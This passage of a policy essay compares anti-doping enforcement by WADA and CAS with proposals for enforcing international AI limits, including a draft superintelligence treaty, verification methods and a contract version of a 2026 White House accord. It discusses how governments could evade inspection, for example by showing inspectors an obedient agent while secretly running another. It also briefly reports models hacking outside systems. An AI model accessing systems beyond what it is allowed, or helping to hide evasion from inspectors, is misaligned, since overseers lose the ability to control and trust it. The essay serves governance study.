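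WADA could check the new copy because a whistleblower had already given it an older one. Its experts compared the two and found that someone had removed evidence of positive tests. Brooklyn Law School's *CAS reduces Russia Doping Sanctions, in Blow to Clean Athletes* explains that the manipulation also included backdated computer files and false messages meant to incriminate Rodchenkov.

The recovered data eventually helped to convict athletes, but very slowly. In April 2026 CAS found that four Russian rowers had used three steroids in the summer of 2014. According to the International Testing Agency (ITA), an independent body that runs anti-doping programmes, three of the rowers received bans that had already expired in July 2023, and the fourth received no ban. All four lost their results from mid-2014 to the end of 2015, but the ruling did not stop any of them from competing.

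A government hiding a dangerous AI programme could tamper with evidence as Russia did, and it would usually control the buildings, computers and staff as well as the records. Inspectors should send copies of test results and training records abroad as they collect them, before anyone has a reason to alter them. They should also protect employees who report tampering, since WADA learned of the Russian scheme from people who had worked in or near it.

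### The 2020 award

In December 2019 WADA alleged that RUSADA had broken the Code by failing to provide an authentic copy of the data, and proposed four years of sanctions. CIS Arbitration's *WADA v. RUSADA Case Heard in the Court of Arbitration for Sport* (2020) notes that these included keeping Russian government officials off the governing bodies of Code signatories. RUSADA disputed the allegation, and three CAS arbitrators ruled on the case in December 2020.

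CAS (2020) held RUSADA responsible even though it had not controlled the laboratory's data. The arbitrators reasoned that outsiders can corrupt an anti-doping programme, and that WADA has to act through its signatories to prevent this, if necessary by holding them strictly liable. WADA had to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than in cases against athletes.

This reasoning let WADA respond to the conduct of a government that had never agreed to arbitrate. An AI agreement could similarly make a national AI institute or a state-backed developer answerable for interference by its government. That would be harsh on an institute that could not prevent the interference, but without such a rule a government could escape consequences by having a ministry outside the agreement destroy the evidence.

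The arbitrators agreed that RUSADA had broken the Code but halved the sanction to two years. They considered what was proportionate and wanted to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to compete clean. Russia lost its flag and anthem at the Olympics and world championships, but its athletes could still compete under a neutral name. The arbitrators also rejected WADA's proposal to make athletes first show that the scandal did not implicate them.

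The financial penalty was small. CAS ordered RUSADA to pay WADA 400,000 Swiss francs and a fine of $100,000 or 10 percent of its 2019 income, whichever was lower. RUSADA also had to pay 80 percent of the arbitration costs. It chose not to appeal, according to the Russian Olympic Committee's *The ROC accepts RUSADA's position with understanding*.

WADA (2020) said the CAS ruling largely confirmed its recommendations. Tygart, in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on Russia CAS Appeal*, called it a "weak, watered-down outcome". Tygart had the better argument on the sanction, because a Russian team of 335 athletes still went to the Tokyo Olympics in 2021 and 209 went to Beijing in 2022, according to WTOP's *IOC urges sports to let Belarus athletes compete again without vetting* (2026). The Tokyo team won 71 medals.

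The two-year period ended in December 2022, but RUSADA is still non-compliant. A September 2022 audit had found that Russian sports law did not conform to the Code. RUSADA disputed the finding, and WADA took the disagreement to CAS as a second case, according to eNCA's *WADA sends Russian anti-doping agency case to arbitration*. Russia did not change the law until June 2026. The law now requires Russian anti-doping rules to incorporate the Code, according to Athletics Illustrated.

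In August, Russia's sports minister said that the second case was ending in a settlement and that Russia was ready to pay its overdue contributions to WADA (Балакирев, 2026, *Дегтярев заявил, что ожидает восстановления РУСАДА в правах осенью*). WADA still had to audit RUSADA before reinstating it, but in September RUSADA's head said WADA considered a visit to Russia unsafe (Псковское агентство информации, 2026, *WADA пока не готово приехать в Россию для проверки РУСАДА*). On 6 November, WADA confirmed that RUSADA remained non-compliant (Teige, 2026, *Who Checks Russia’s Skiers?*). Later that month, WADA's president said trust in RUSADA was still very limited (Ушакова, 2026, *В WADA заявили о сохранении низкого доверия к антидопинговой системе России*).

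### Closer review of compulsory arbitration

The New York Convention limits what courts may review largely because the parties chose arbitration. That reason is much weaker when an athlete must accept CAS arbitration or give up an international career. In summer 2025, two European courts ruled that CAS awards need closer scrutiny in some circumstances. Neither case involved doping, but both rulings could affect any system that makes arbitration a condition of access.

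Caster Semenya, a South African runner, brought the first case. World Athletics, the sport's federation, required women with high natural testosterone to lower it with hormone treatment if they wanted to compete in middle-distance races. ASIL recounts that CAS upheld the rules in 2019 and that Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court rejected Semenya's appeal in 2020. She then took Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights.

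On 10 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated Semenya's right to a fair hearing. CAS had mandatory and exclusive jurisdiction over the dispute, which concerned serious personal rights, and only the Swiss court could review the award. The European Court held that the Swiss court should therefore have conducted a "particularly rigorous examination". PILA's *Grand Chamber Finds Switzerland Failed to Ensure Fair Hearing in Semenya Case* (2025) explains that the Swiss court had instead relied on a narrow interpretation of public policy. Strasbourg Observers (2025) notes that the judges also mentioned a "structural imbalance" in sports arbitration, where the federations that write the rules have much more power than the athletes who must follow them.

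The ruling concerned the quality of the Swiss court's review and did not strike down the testosterone rules. The judges declined to consider Semenya's complaints about private life, discrimination and the lack of an effective remedy because she had no territorial link with Switzerland for those complaints, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *ECtHR Grand Chamber Ruling in Semenya v. Switzerland* (2025).

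The second case concerned RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club that had sold investors a share in its players' future transfer fees. FIFA, football's world governing body, prohibits this and banned the club from registering players for a time. CAS upheld most of the sanction, and the Swiss court left the award in place. Seraing also sued in Belgium, arguing that FIFA's rules broke EU law. Belgium's highest court then asked the EU Court of Justice how far national courts could review the CAS award (Sportlegis, 2025).

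On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice held that national courts may not treat a CAS award as final if the dispute is linked to sport as an economic activity in the EU and no court of a member state has properly reviewed whether the award conforms to EU public policy (Wolters Kluwer, *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration*). Review by a Swiss court is not enough, because Switzerland is outside the EU. Courts in member states must be able to examine compliance with EU public policy even if neither party raises it, according to Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals*. They must also be able to suspend an award in the meantime.

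White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling* points out that the judges accepted compulsory arbitration as potentially legitimate, partly because sport needs uniform decisions. A world championship would be very hard to run if a ban were valid in Brussels but void in Tokyo. The court's adviser, Tamara Ćapeta, had recommended requiring member states to create a direct action to annul CAS awards, but the judges did not do so. Verfassungsblog's *Game, Set, Review* (2025) calls the result "restrained but meaningful".

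Suppose the largest cloud companies agreed to serve only AI developers that accepted safety tests and arbitration. A developer that needed their computers could say it had no real choice but to accept. In the EU, it could also argue that the companies were illegally combining against a customer in breach of competition law, which would raise a question of EU public policy. The reasoning in *Seraing* would give a court good grounds to examine that argument closely, although the judgment concerns sport.

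The *Semenya* ruling would help the developer less, because the judges required rigorous review partly because Semenya's bodily integrity and dignity were at stake. A large company with its own lawyers also has much more bargaining power than a runner. Still, the cloud companies would be wise to publish objective criteria for exclusion and leave the decision to arbitrators whom neither they nor the developer's competitors control.

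If an AI agreement lets developers freely refuse arbitration, courts have a strong reason to respect the awards, but the most careless developers can stay out. Making arbitration a condition of access to computing power would cover more of them but invite more litigation.

### Exclusion instead of seizure

The threat of exclusion appears to have worked quickly in Kenya, where the anti-doping agency seems to have made more progress in three weeks than in the previous 16 months. In September 2025, WADA (2025) alleged that the agency was non-compliant because it had still not corrected several critical problems from a May 2024 audit. The agency had 21 days to dispute the allegation. It made "significant and demonstrable progress" before the deadline, and WADA moved it to a watchlist, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA adds NADO Kenya to compliance ‘watchlist’*. Kenya had a lot to lose, since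 running is its most successful sport.

Russia had more medals at stake but also much more influence, and the CAS sanction barely reduced its participation. Sports bodies imposed far tighter restrictions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, without needing an arbitral award. Only 32 athletes from Russia and Belarus combined competed at the 2024 Paris Olympics, and they won five medals, according to WNYC's *International Olympic Committee lifts Russia suspension ahead of 2028 LA Games*. The severity of the exclusion depended on the organisers' willingness to impose it, which was much greater over the war than over doping.

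They can also change their minds before the original problem is solved. In July 2026 the IOC (2026) provisionally lifted its suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee and withdrew its recommended restrictions on Russian athletes, although RUSADA was still non-compliant. The suspension had concerned sports organisations in occupied parts of Ukraine. To address doubts about doping, the IOC required the ITA to take over the national testing programme for returning Russians. Athletes must also undergo several tests before returning to international competition.

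That is a reasonable compromise, because it lets athletes compete without relying on RUSADA's assurances. But the testers still need access to athletes in Russia, and Tygart has warned that the 2028 Los Angeles Games could repeat the Sochi scandal, according to Michigan Public (2026). Individual federations can also ignore the IOC's guidance. Track and field has said it will keep its restrictions, according to WGAU's *Kremlin hails 'important step' as IOC eases Olympic restrictions on Russia* (2026).

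Exclusion would be faster than pursuing assets through the courts, as in the Yukos case. A cloud provider that found a developer in breach could cut off the developer's computing power within hours, without a court order. The developer's contract would have to allow this, and an arbitrator should be available within days to correct a mistake. CAS ruled on Valieva's case within days at the Beijing Games.

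But athletes have no substitute for the Olympics, whereas an excluded developer may have its own data centres or find another supplier. A government running a secret programme would probably have both options. Exclusion also would not compensate people harmed by a model, so their claims would still depend on the Convention.

The Olympics can carry on without one skater, but a cloud provider that cuts off a developer in breach might lose one of its largest customers to a competitor. Providers would be less tempted to keep serving such a developer if all the major ones promised to cut it off and could enforce that promise against each other through arbitration.

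An AI testing body would also need secure funding. Carveth (2026) reports in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* that the US government has left $11.4 million in dues to WADA unpaid since 2023, and that WADA's own risk committee now considers the agency's finances its biggest risk. Russia stopped paying too. If an AI testing body relied on yearly payments from Washington and Beijing, it could face the same pressure whenever it criticised one of them. A levy on chips or computing power, collected by the suppliers, would be safer.

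## The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence: enforcement by governments

Sports bodies can turn away a banned athlete without asking a government, but no private body has that much power over the leading AI developers. Some researchers therefore want governments to enforce limits on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles under which governments would detect breaches, rule on them and stop them, by force if necessary.

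The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They believe that nobody knows how to make it safe and that building it too soon could kill everyone, so they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. They accept that a halt would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead in AI, and that governments were not ready to agree to one in 2025.

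### Limits on training and chips

The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, less than the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

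The draft also controls chips to make these limits enforceable. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. The table uses estimates from Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed.

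| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The cluster limit follows from the last row. Someone with 16 chips could train a small model in a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. A large data centre could reach it in a few hours, so the draft stations inspectors inside such facilities permanently.

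### An executive council of two

An executive council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others later. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates inspections, and would decide whether a country had broken the rules. Its decisions would require consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's actions. Other countries could raise complaints and sometimes join discussions, but would have no vote.

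Suppose Japan suspects that a data centre in China is carrying out a banned training run. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If Japan is not satisfied, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the council agrees, China must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the council finds a breach, it can order closer monitoring, make China give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

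This timetable is very fast for a treaty, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s could still complete about four training runs at the limit while Japan waited for an explanation. The delay matters less for a much larger run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take the same cluster about four months and give inspectors a reasonable chance of stopping it.

The more serious problem is that China sits on the council and could block both the inspection and the finding. The United States could protect itself in the same way, because the draft does not require an accused member to abstain. The draft limits the damage by requiring the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments, so a veto could stop the council from acting but could not hide the technical body's evidence from the other power.

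That other power could then take protective action on its own. The draft allows any member to do so if it has credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. The member may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Except in an emergency, it should try measures such as sanctions first. It must explain its action publicly and stop once the danger has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but again by consensus, so an American or Chinese attacker could block any criticism of itself.

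Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. This reading is contentious because the Charter refers to self-defence after "an armed attack", and a training run is not one. They also cite the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They add that precedents show such measures are possible but do not show that they work.

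Threats of this kind might deter a small country. They are much less convincing between the United States and China, because an air strike on either could start a nuclear war. A government whose data centre had just been bombed might also break its promise not to retaliate.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria

Scher and colleagues took most of their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. That treaty gives a country ten days to answer a question about its compliance, and they shortened this to five. The treaty also provides for challenge inspections, lets an executive council recommend remedies, and sends the most serious cases to the UN Security Council.

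The draft agreement adopts a weaker version of the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections. Under the treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. The draft allows an inspection only if every council member agrees. Even under the treaty's stronger rule, no country requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years.

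Chemical attacks continued in Syria even after the Security Council took up its case. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The Council unanimously ordered it to give up its chemical weapons and threatened measures if it disobeyed, and Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

In 2015 the Security Council appointed investigators to identify the attackers. The next year, the investigators concluded that Syrian government forces had used chlorine three times. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to impose sanctions. Five weeks later, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for that attack too, but Russia vetoed the extension of their mandate and their work ended.

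The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the sarin attack, without the Security Council's approval. The strike did not end the chemical attacks, and a year later, after one in Douma, the United States struck again with Britain and France.

The treaty's other members eventually got around the veto. In 2018 they voted to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation. These steps put the facts on record but did little to penalise the Syrian government.

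An AI treaty could copy this separation of fact-finding from punishment. The technical body could have the right to inspect and publish its findings without the council's consent, even if sanctions still needed a vote. In the current draft, the body's head may publish details that could reduce the risk of human extinction, but any council member can veto the body's decisions. In an agreement between the United States and China, the council would be even easier to paralyse than the Security Council was over Syria, because its two members would also be the states most likely to be suspected of violations.

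### Evidence of a breach

An arbitral tribunal would need much of the same evidence as the council. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways of collecting it, from satellite images to chips that report their own misuse, and suggests how a violator might evade each one. Scher and colleagues also estimated how large a computing cluster must be for each method to detect it. The table covers the main kinds of evidence.

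| Evidence | What it can prove | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who bought the chips and where they should be | Smuggled chips; what the owner ran on them | Suppliers, customers and the scale of military computing |
| Power use | That a site uses as much electricity as a large data centre | Small clusters; whether the chips were training a model or running one | Little beyond the site's location and capacity |
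| Data-centre inspection | How many chips are present and, with reliable logs, what they did | Undeclared sites; falsified logs | Code, training data, customers' information and military work |
| Model evaluations | That a model has a particular ability | Abilities the tests fail to reveal; models the developer withholds | The model's strengths and weaknesses |
| Whistleblowers | That a secret project exists, and what its managers intended | Projects with very few staff; anything the informant misunderstood | Whatever the informant knows, including unrelated secrets |

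**Chip records** are a good starting point because few companies make advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Under the draft, countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. But the records would be missing many chips from the start. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Those chips may be widely scattered, but a government that gathered only 10,000 of them could reach the banned level in just over a day.

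**Power use** can help find a hidden site. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about seven megawatts before cooling, while 100 need no more than an office building might. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a violator could put a data centre inside a power station or pump its heat into a lake. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity to check that they were not disguised data centres. Electricity data alone would seldom prove a breach, but it could justify an inspection.

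**Data-centre inspection** provides the strongest evidence of how an operator used its chips. Inspectors could pick jobs from the operator's log, run them again and check that the results matched. They could also replace the cables between chips with slower ones, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Eventually the chips might keep a secure record of their use. A 2024 estimate was that such chips would take two to five years to develop, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025. Until the technology is ready, inspectors would have to stay on site or ensure that the chips were switched off.

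Model evaluations have a smaller role in the draft. Ideally, the agreement would limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits computing power instead. The technical body would test permitted models mainly to check whether the limits were still low enough. If the tests showed that a small, approved model was surprisingly capable, that could also be a sign that its developer had used forbidden research.

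**Whistleblowers** could reveal what the other methods miss, including projects on military bases. The draft forbids retaliation against them, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and requires members to offer them asylum. It does not pay them, because governments might see payment as bribing their citizens to betray them. Payment can work, though. Wasil and colleagues cite a case from 2016 in which three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money by the American bank Merrill Lynch.

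This source of evidence may be getting weaker. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that an AI agent loyal only to its government would be less likely than a human official to report a breach. As agents take over more of the work of AI research, a secret project will need fewer people who might have second thoughts and report it.

Better evidence also tends to expose more secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The two sides settled for a treaty that left out underground tests.

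Daley expects AI to make this trade-off harder. If AI helps inspectors analyse data, they will detect more violations but also deduce more secrets from the same records, which would give each government a reason to release less. Daley therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China could still carry out large training runs but would declare them and let each other monitor them. That would reveal less than a full ban on large runs and would give both countries some warning. It would not stop either from building a dangerous system, and a country that expected a lasting advantage from building one first would have little reason to agree.

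### More efficient training

A limit on computing power gets weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

If efficiency tripled each year, training a model would take 27 times less computation after three years. A model that once needed 10^24 FLOP, or two years on 16 H100s, would then take the same chips 27 days. To keep the original protection, the technical body would have to cut the limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to less than one. If efficiency improved sixfold each year instead, the 16 chips would need less than four days. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers, which the draft describes as both impractical and wrong.

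To keep AI training from becoming more efficient, the draft agreement would prohibit or control research on better general training methods, faster AI chips, and ways of spreading training across many small sites. Each country would punish violations under its own law. Inspectors could interview researchers, check where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only a few hundred are critical.

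That is few enough to monitor, but a handful of people can develop a new idea, perhaps with only ordinary computers. One good idea can matter a great deal. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed to about a seventh. The ban would also face legal trouble. The United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but its Supreme Court has never decided whether that is compatible with free speech.

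The compute limit could probably delay a dangerous system by a few years even if the research ban worked badly. A delay of decades would require the ban to work well in every country with capable researchers, and governments have much less experience checking what people study than counting equipment.

One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. In August 2025, the draft treated existing models as not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so it could let people keep running them and concentrate on stopping new training. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading developers. An agreement signed today would probably also have to control what some existing models do, which, according to the draft, would require more intrusive monitoring.

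### Leaving the agreement

The draft has no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its "supreme interests", a condition also used in the chemical weapons treaty. During that year it would have to surrender or disable all its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still take protective action against it after it left.

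A small country might accept those terms, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over its chip factories as it withdrew. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, left out of the text, in which each of the two powers could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. That would solve the problem of execution more directly than any court order, but both countries would have to trust that nobody would trigger the switches by mistake, hack them or use them in an unrelated dispute.

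Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes instead that members cannot switch off each other's computers and comply mainly to protect their reputations. On that view, an agreement that is too hard to leave makes cheating more likely. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. If the members could not agree on the conditions for resuming, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. Extraordinary events would allow a member to leave earlier, with four months' notice.

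The four-month notice period is based on the time it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction started would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. The draft's 12 months are instead meant to let the remaining members make sure that the country leaving is not a threat.

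Earlier treaties suggest that neither period would hold back a determined government for long. Finke reviews eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under its "extraordinary events" clause. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. A fixed term has a weakness too, because developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the last year preparing to race.

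For AI, the length of the notice period matters less than whether the departing country keeps its chips. A country with 100,000 H100s can reach the banned level of compute within hours of leaving, whether it gave four months' notice or twelve.

### Other proposals

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a less drastic treaty, under which public AI safety institutes could pause dangerous development. The institutes would test any model above a compute threshold during training, with access to its inner workings. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

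Each state would be responsible for carrying out a pause on its own territory. This is quick if its government agrees with the institutes. If not, other countries would need a way to put pressure on it. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade one of the most promising incentives. In one proposal they review, an international organisation would certify countries that enforced its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This resembles excluding athletes from competition, and it would have a similar weakness if the excluded country had a large enough market of its own.

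Another approach would make companies and individuals answerable to an international body. Pearce argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that comparisons with arms control are incomplete because private companies do most AI development. The International Criminal Court already enforces international duties against people rather than states. Its statute sets out in detail how countries must help with evidence and arrests, and the court acts only when national authorities fail to act. An AI treaty could borrow both features.

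Pearce does not suggest sending developers to the International Criminal Court. The court tries individuals rather than companies, and states would be unlikely to give it authority over AI. The United States and China have not joined it. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments could consider making it a crime against humanity to build superintelligence deliberately at humanity's expense. The threat of prosecution might deter senior researchers who want to travel, but a trial would come too late to stop the model.

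A third proposal is to build compliance into AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents that obey their government except when an instruction would break a particular treaty. Such an agent would refuse to help with a banned cyberattack, for example, so nobody would have to sue afterwards. The paper argues that this would reduce the need for intrusive inspections and stop agents from breaking a treaty on their own initiative.

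The proposal covers agents that governments deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work. A government could also show inspectors an obedient agent and secretly use a different one, so other countries would still need to check which models were running on its computers. The proposal therefore depends on much the same access to data centres as the draft agreement. It might be most useful after inspectors had that access, because they could then check an agent's design once instead of watching everything it did.

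### Why governments, and what they leave out

Scher and colleagues want governments to enforce the agreement because they think a halt has to cover the whole world. If one company stops, its competitors carry on. They estimate that even an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Governments also control the satellites, intelligence services and police needed to find hidden chips, and they can send people to switch off a data centre.

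Enforcement by governments also makes it easier to use intelligence as evidence. Much of the information about a secret project would come from spies and intercepted messages. A government can act on this information without revealing where it came from, but an arbitral tribunal generally has to show the evidence to the accused, and intelligence agencies often forbid even allies to pass on what they receive. A claimant might therefore know that a country was cheating but be unable to prove it in an arbitration. Governments can also act without waiting years for the courts or arguing about state immunity.

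The draft applies to private developers only through their own governments. Each member promises to stop every company in its territory from exceeding the limits and to punish forbidden research. This works as long as the government wants to enforce the rules. If the United States ignored a breach by an American developer, a testing institute in Europe could not bring a claim under the draft. European governments could complain to the council, but the United States has a veto there. China could threaten protective action, but that would be far too dangerous a response to, say, a developer withholding some test data.

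Pearce also points out that a company might do its forbidden work in a country with lax rules and sell the result elsewhere. The draft is meant to prevent this by recruiting nearly every country and denying chips to the rest, but the loophole would remain until almost all countries had joined. A duty that bound the company itself would apply wherever it operated.

A contract with the developer could create that duty, and it would suit the smaller breaches for which sanctions are too clumsy. A treaty could reach companies that would otherwise refuse to sign by making an arbitration agreement a condition of buying large numbers of chips. The draft already requires the technical body to approve every transfer of AI chips between or within member countries, so the body could check that the buyer had signed. The condition would have to be in the treaty, because otherwise the United States or China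 could veto it whenever it affected one of their own companies.

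## The White House Accord rewritten as an enforceable agreement

On 29 September 2026, six American companies promised to control and audit their most advanced AI models. Their promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Nobody can enforce the accord, but it is a good text to rewrite as a contract because leading developers have already accepted some of what an enforceable agreement would need, including outside auditors.

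### What the companies signed

President Trump signed the accord with six executives, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed, as did Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Elon Musk for his company xAI. The text fits on one page, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

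1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
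4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the repairs happen.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports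 that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A contract would have to identify its signatories more precisely. Most reports from September name Musk's company as xAI, while those from December name SpaceX. A claimant would need to know which company made the promise.

### Self-regulation and its critics

Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

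A voluntary accord has advantages. It needed no vote in Congress, the companies can revise their standards as the technology changes, and the people who design the controls know the models best. Existing law may also give it some force. Sacks argues that security laws would punish companies for neglecting problems. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has sued companies for breaking public promises about privacy and could try to do the same for promises about safety.

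Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage is done, The News International reports. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomes outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders. Even Amodei called the accord only "a start". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Tom Wheeler, a former American telecoms regulator, made a similar case before the signing in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

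Recent evidence also supports the critics. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team achieves little if executives can ignore it, so someone outside the company needs the right to act on what an auditor finds. A regulator could have that right, as Khanna suggests. A contract could instead give it to a private body abroad, which would keep it even if the US government lost interest.

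### An illustrative contract

The contract in the table is an illustration, and none of the signatories has proposed it. Each developer would sign its own copy with a testing institute in Europe.

| Point | The accord | The illustrative contract |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | "Robust" internal controls | Give the institute 30 days' written notice of any training run above 10^25 FLOP |
| Auditor | Hired by the company, with no stated right of access | Access within 24 hours to logs, power records, staff and the model |
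| Who may bring a claim | Nobody | The institute, or a named institute in another country if the first does not act within ten days |
| Seat and law | None | Geneva, with Swiss law governing both the contract and its arbitration clause |
| Arbitrators | None | Two AI specialists and a lawyer as chair, none with financial ties to a developer |
| Urgent orders | None | An emergency arbitrator can suspend a run within three days |
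| Damages | None | $10 million a day for late notice; $5 billion for deliberately concealing a run |
| Type of relationship | A political pledge | A contract for testing services, which both sides declare commercial |
| Security for payment | None | $5 billion deposited with a bank in a neutral country |

The **duty** is much narrower than the accord's because a tribunal can decide whether the institute received a letter 30 days before a run began, but would struggle to decide whether controls were "robust" or whether a model had entered a computer system in an "unintended" way. The EU AI Act originally presumed that a model poses systemic risk above the same threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic steps. To prevent evasion, the contract would count all training of the same model together and include work by subsidiaries and contractors. Notice gives the auditor time to examine the plans and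 warn the authorities, but it does not make a model safe.

A run might also cross the threshold unexpectedly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make developers file quarterly disclosures to the government on how far they have automated AI research, and report material changes within four business days. The contract could allow the same four business days for reporting an unplanned crossing.

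The **auditor** needs a right of access because most of the evidence is inside the company. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on advanced AI development can be verified and independently audited. Scholefield and colleagues would have auditors examine a developer's information security and governance as well as its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. Under the accord, the auditor's client is the company it inspects. In the illustrative contract, the institute would instead choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund to which all the developers contribute.

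The **claimant** is a European institute partly because all six signatories are American, and American courts do not apply the New York Convention to purely domestic relationships. The institute would recover only its costs if it won, so it would have no financial motive to bring weak claims. The rest of the damages would go to an independent fund for safety research and for people harmed by AI.

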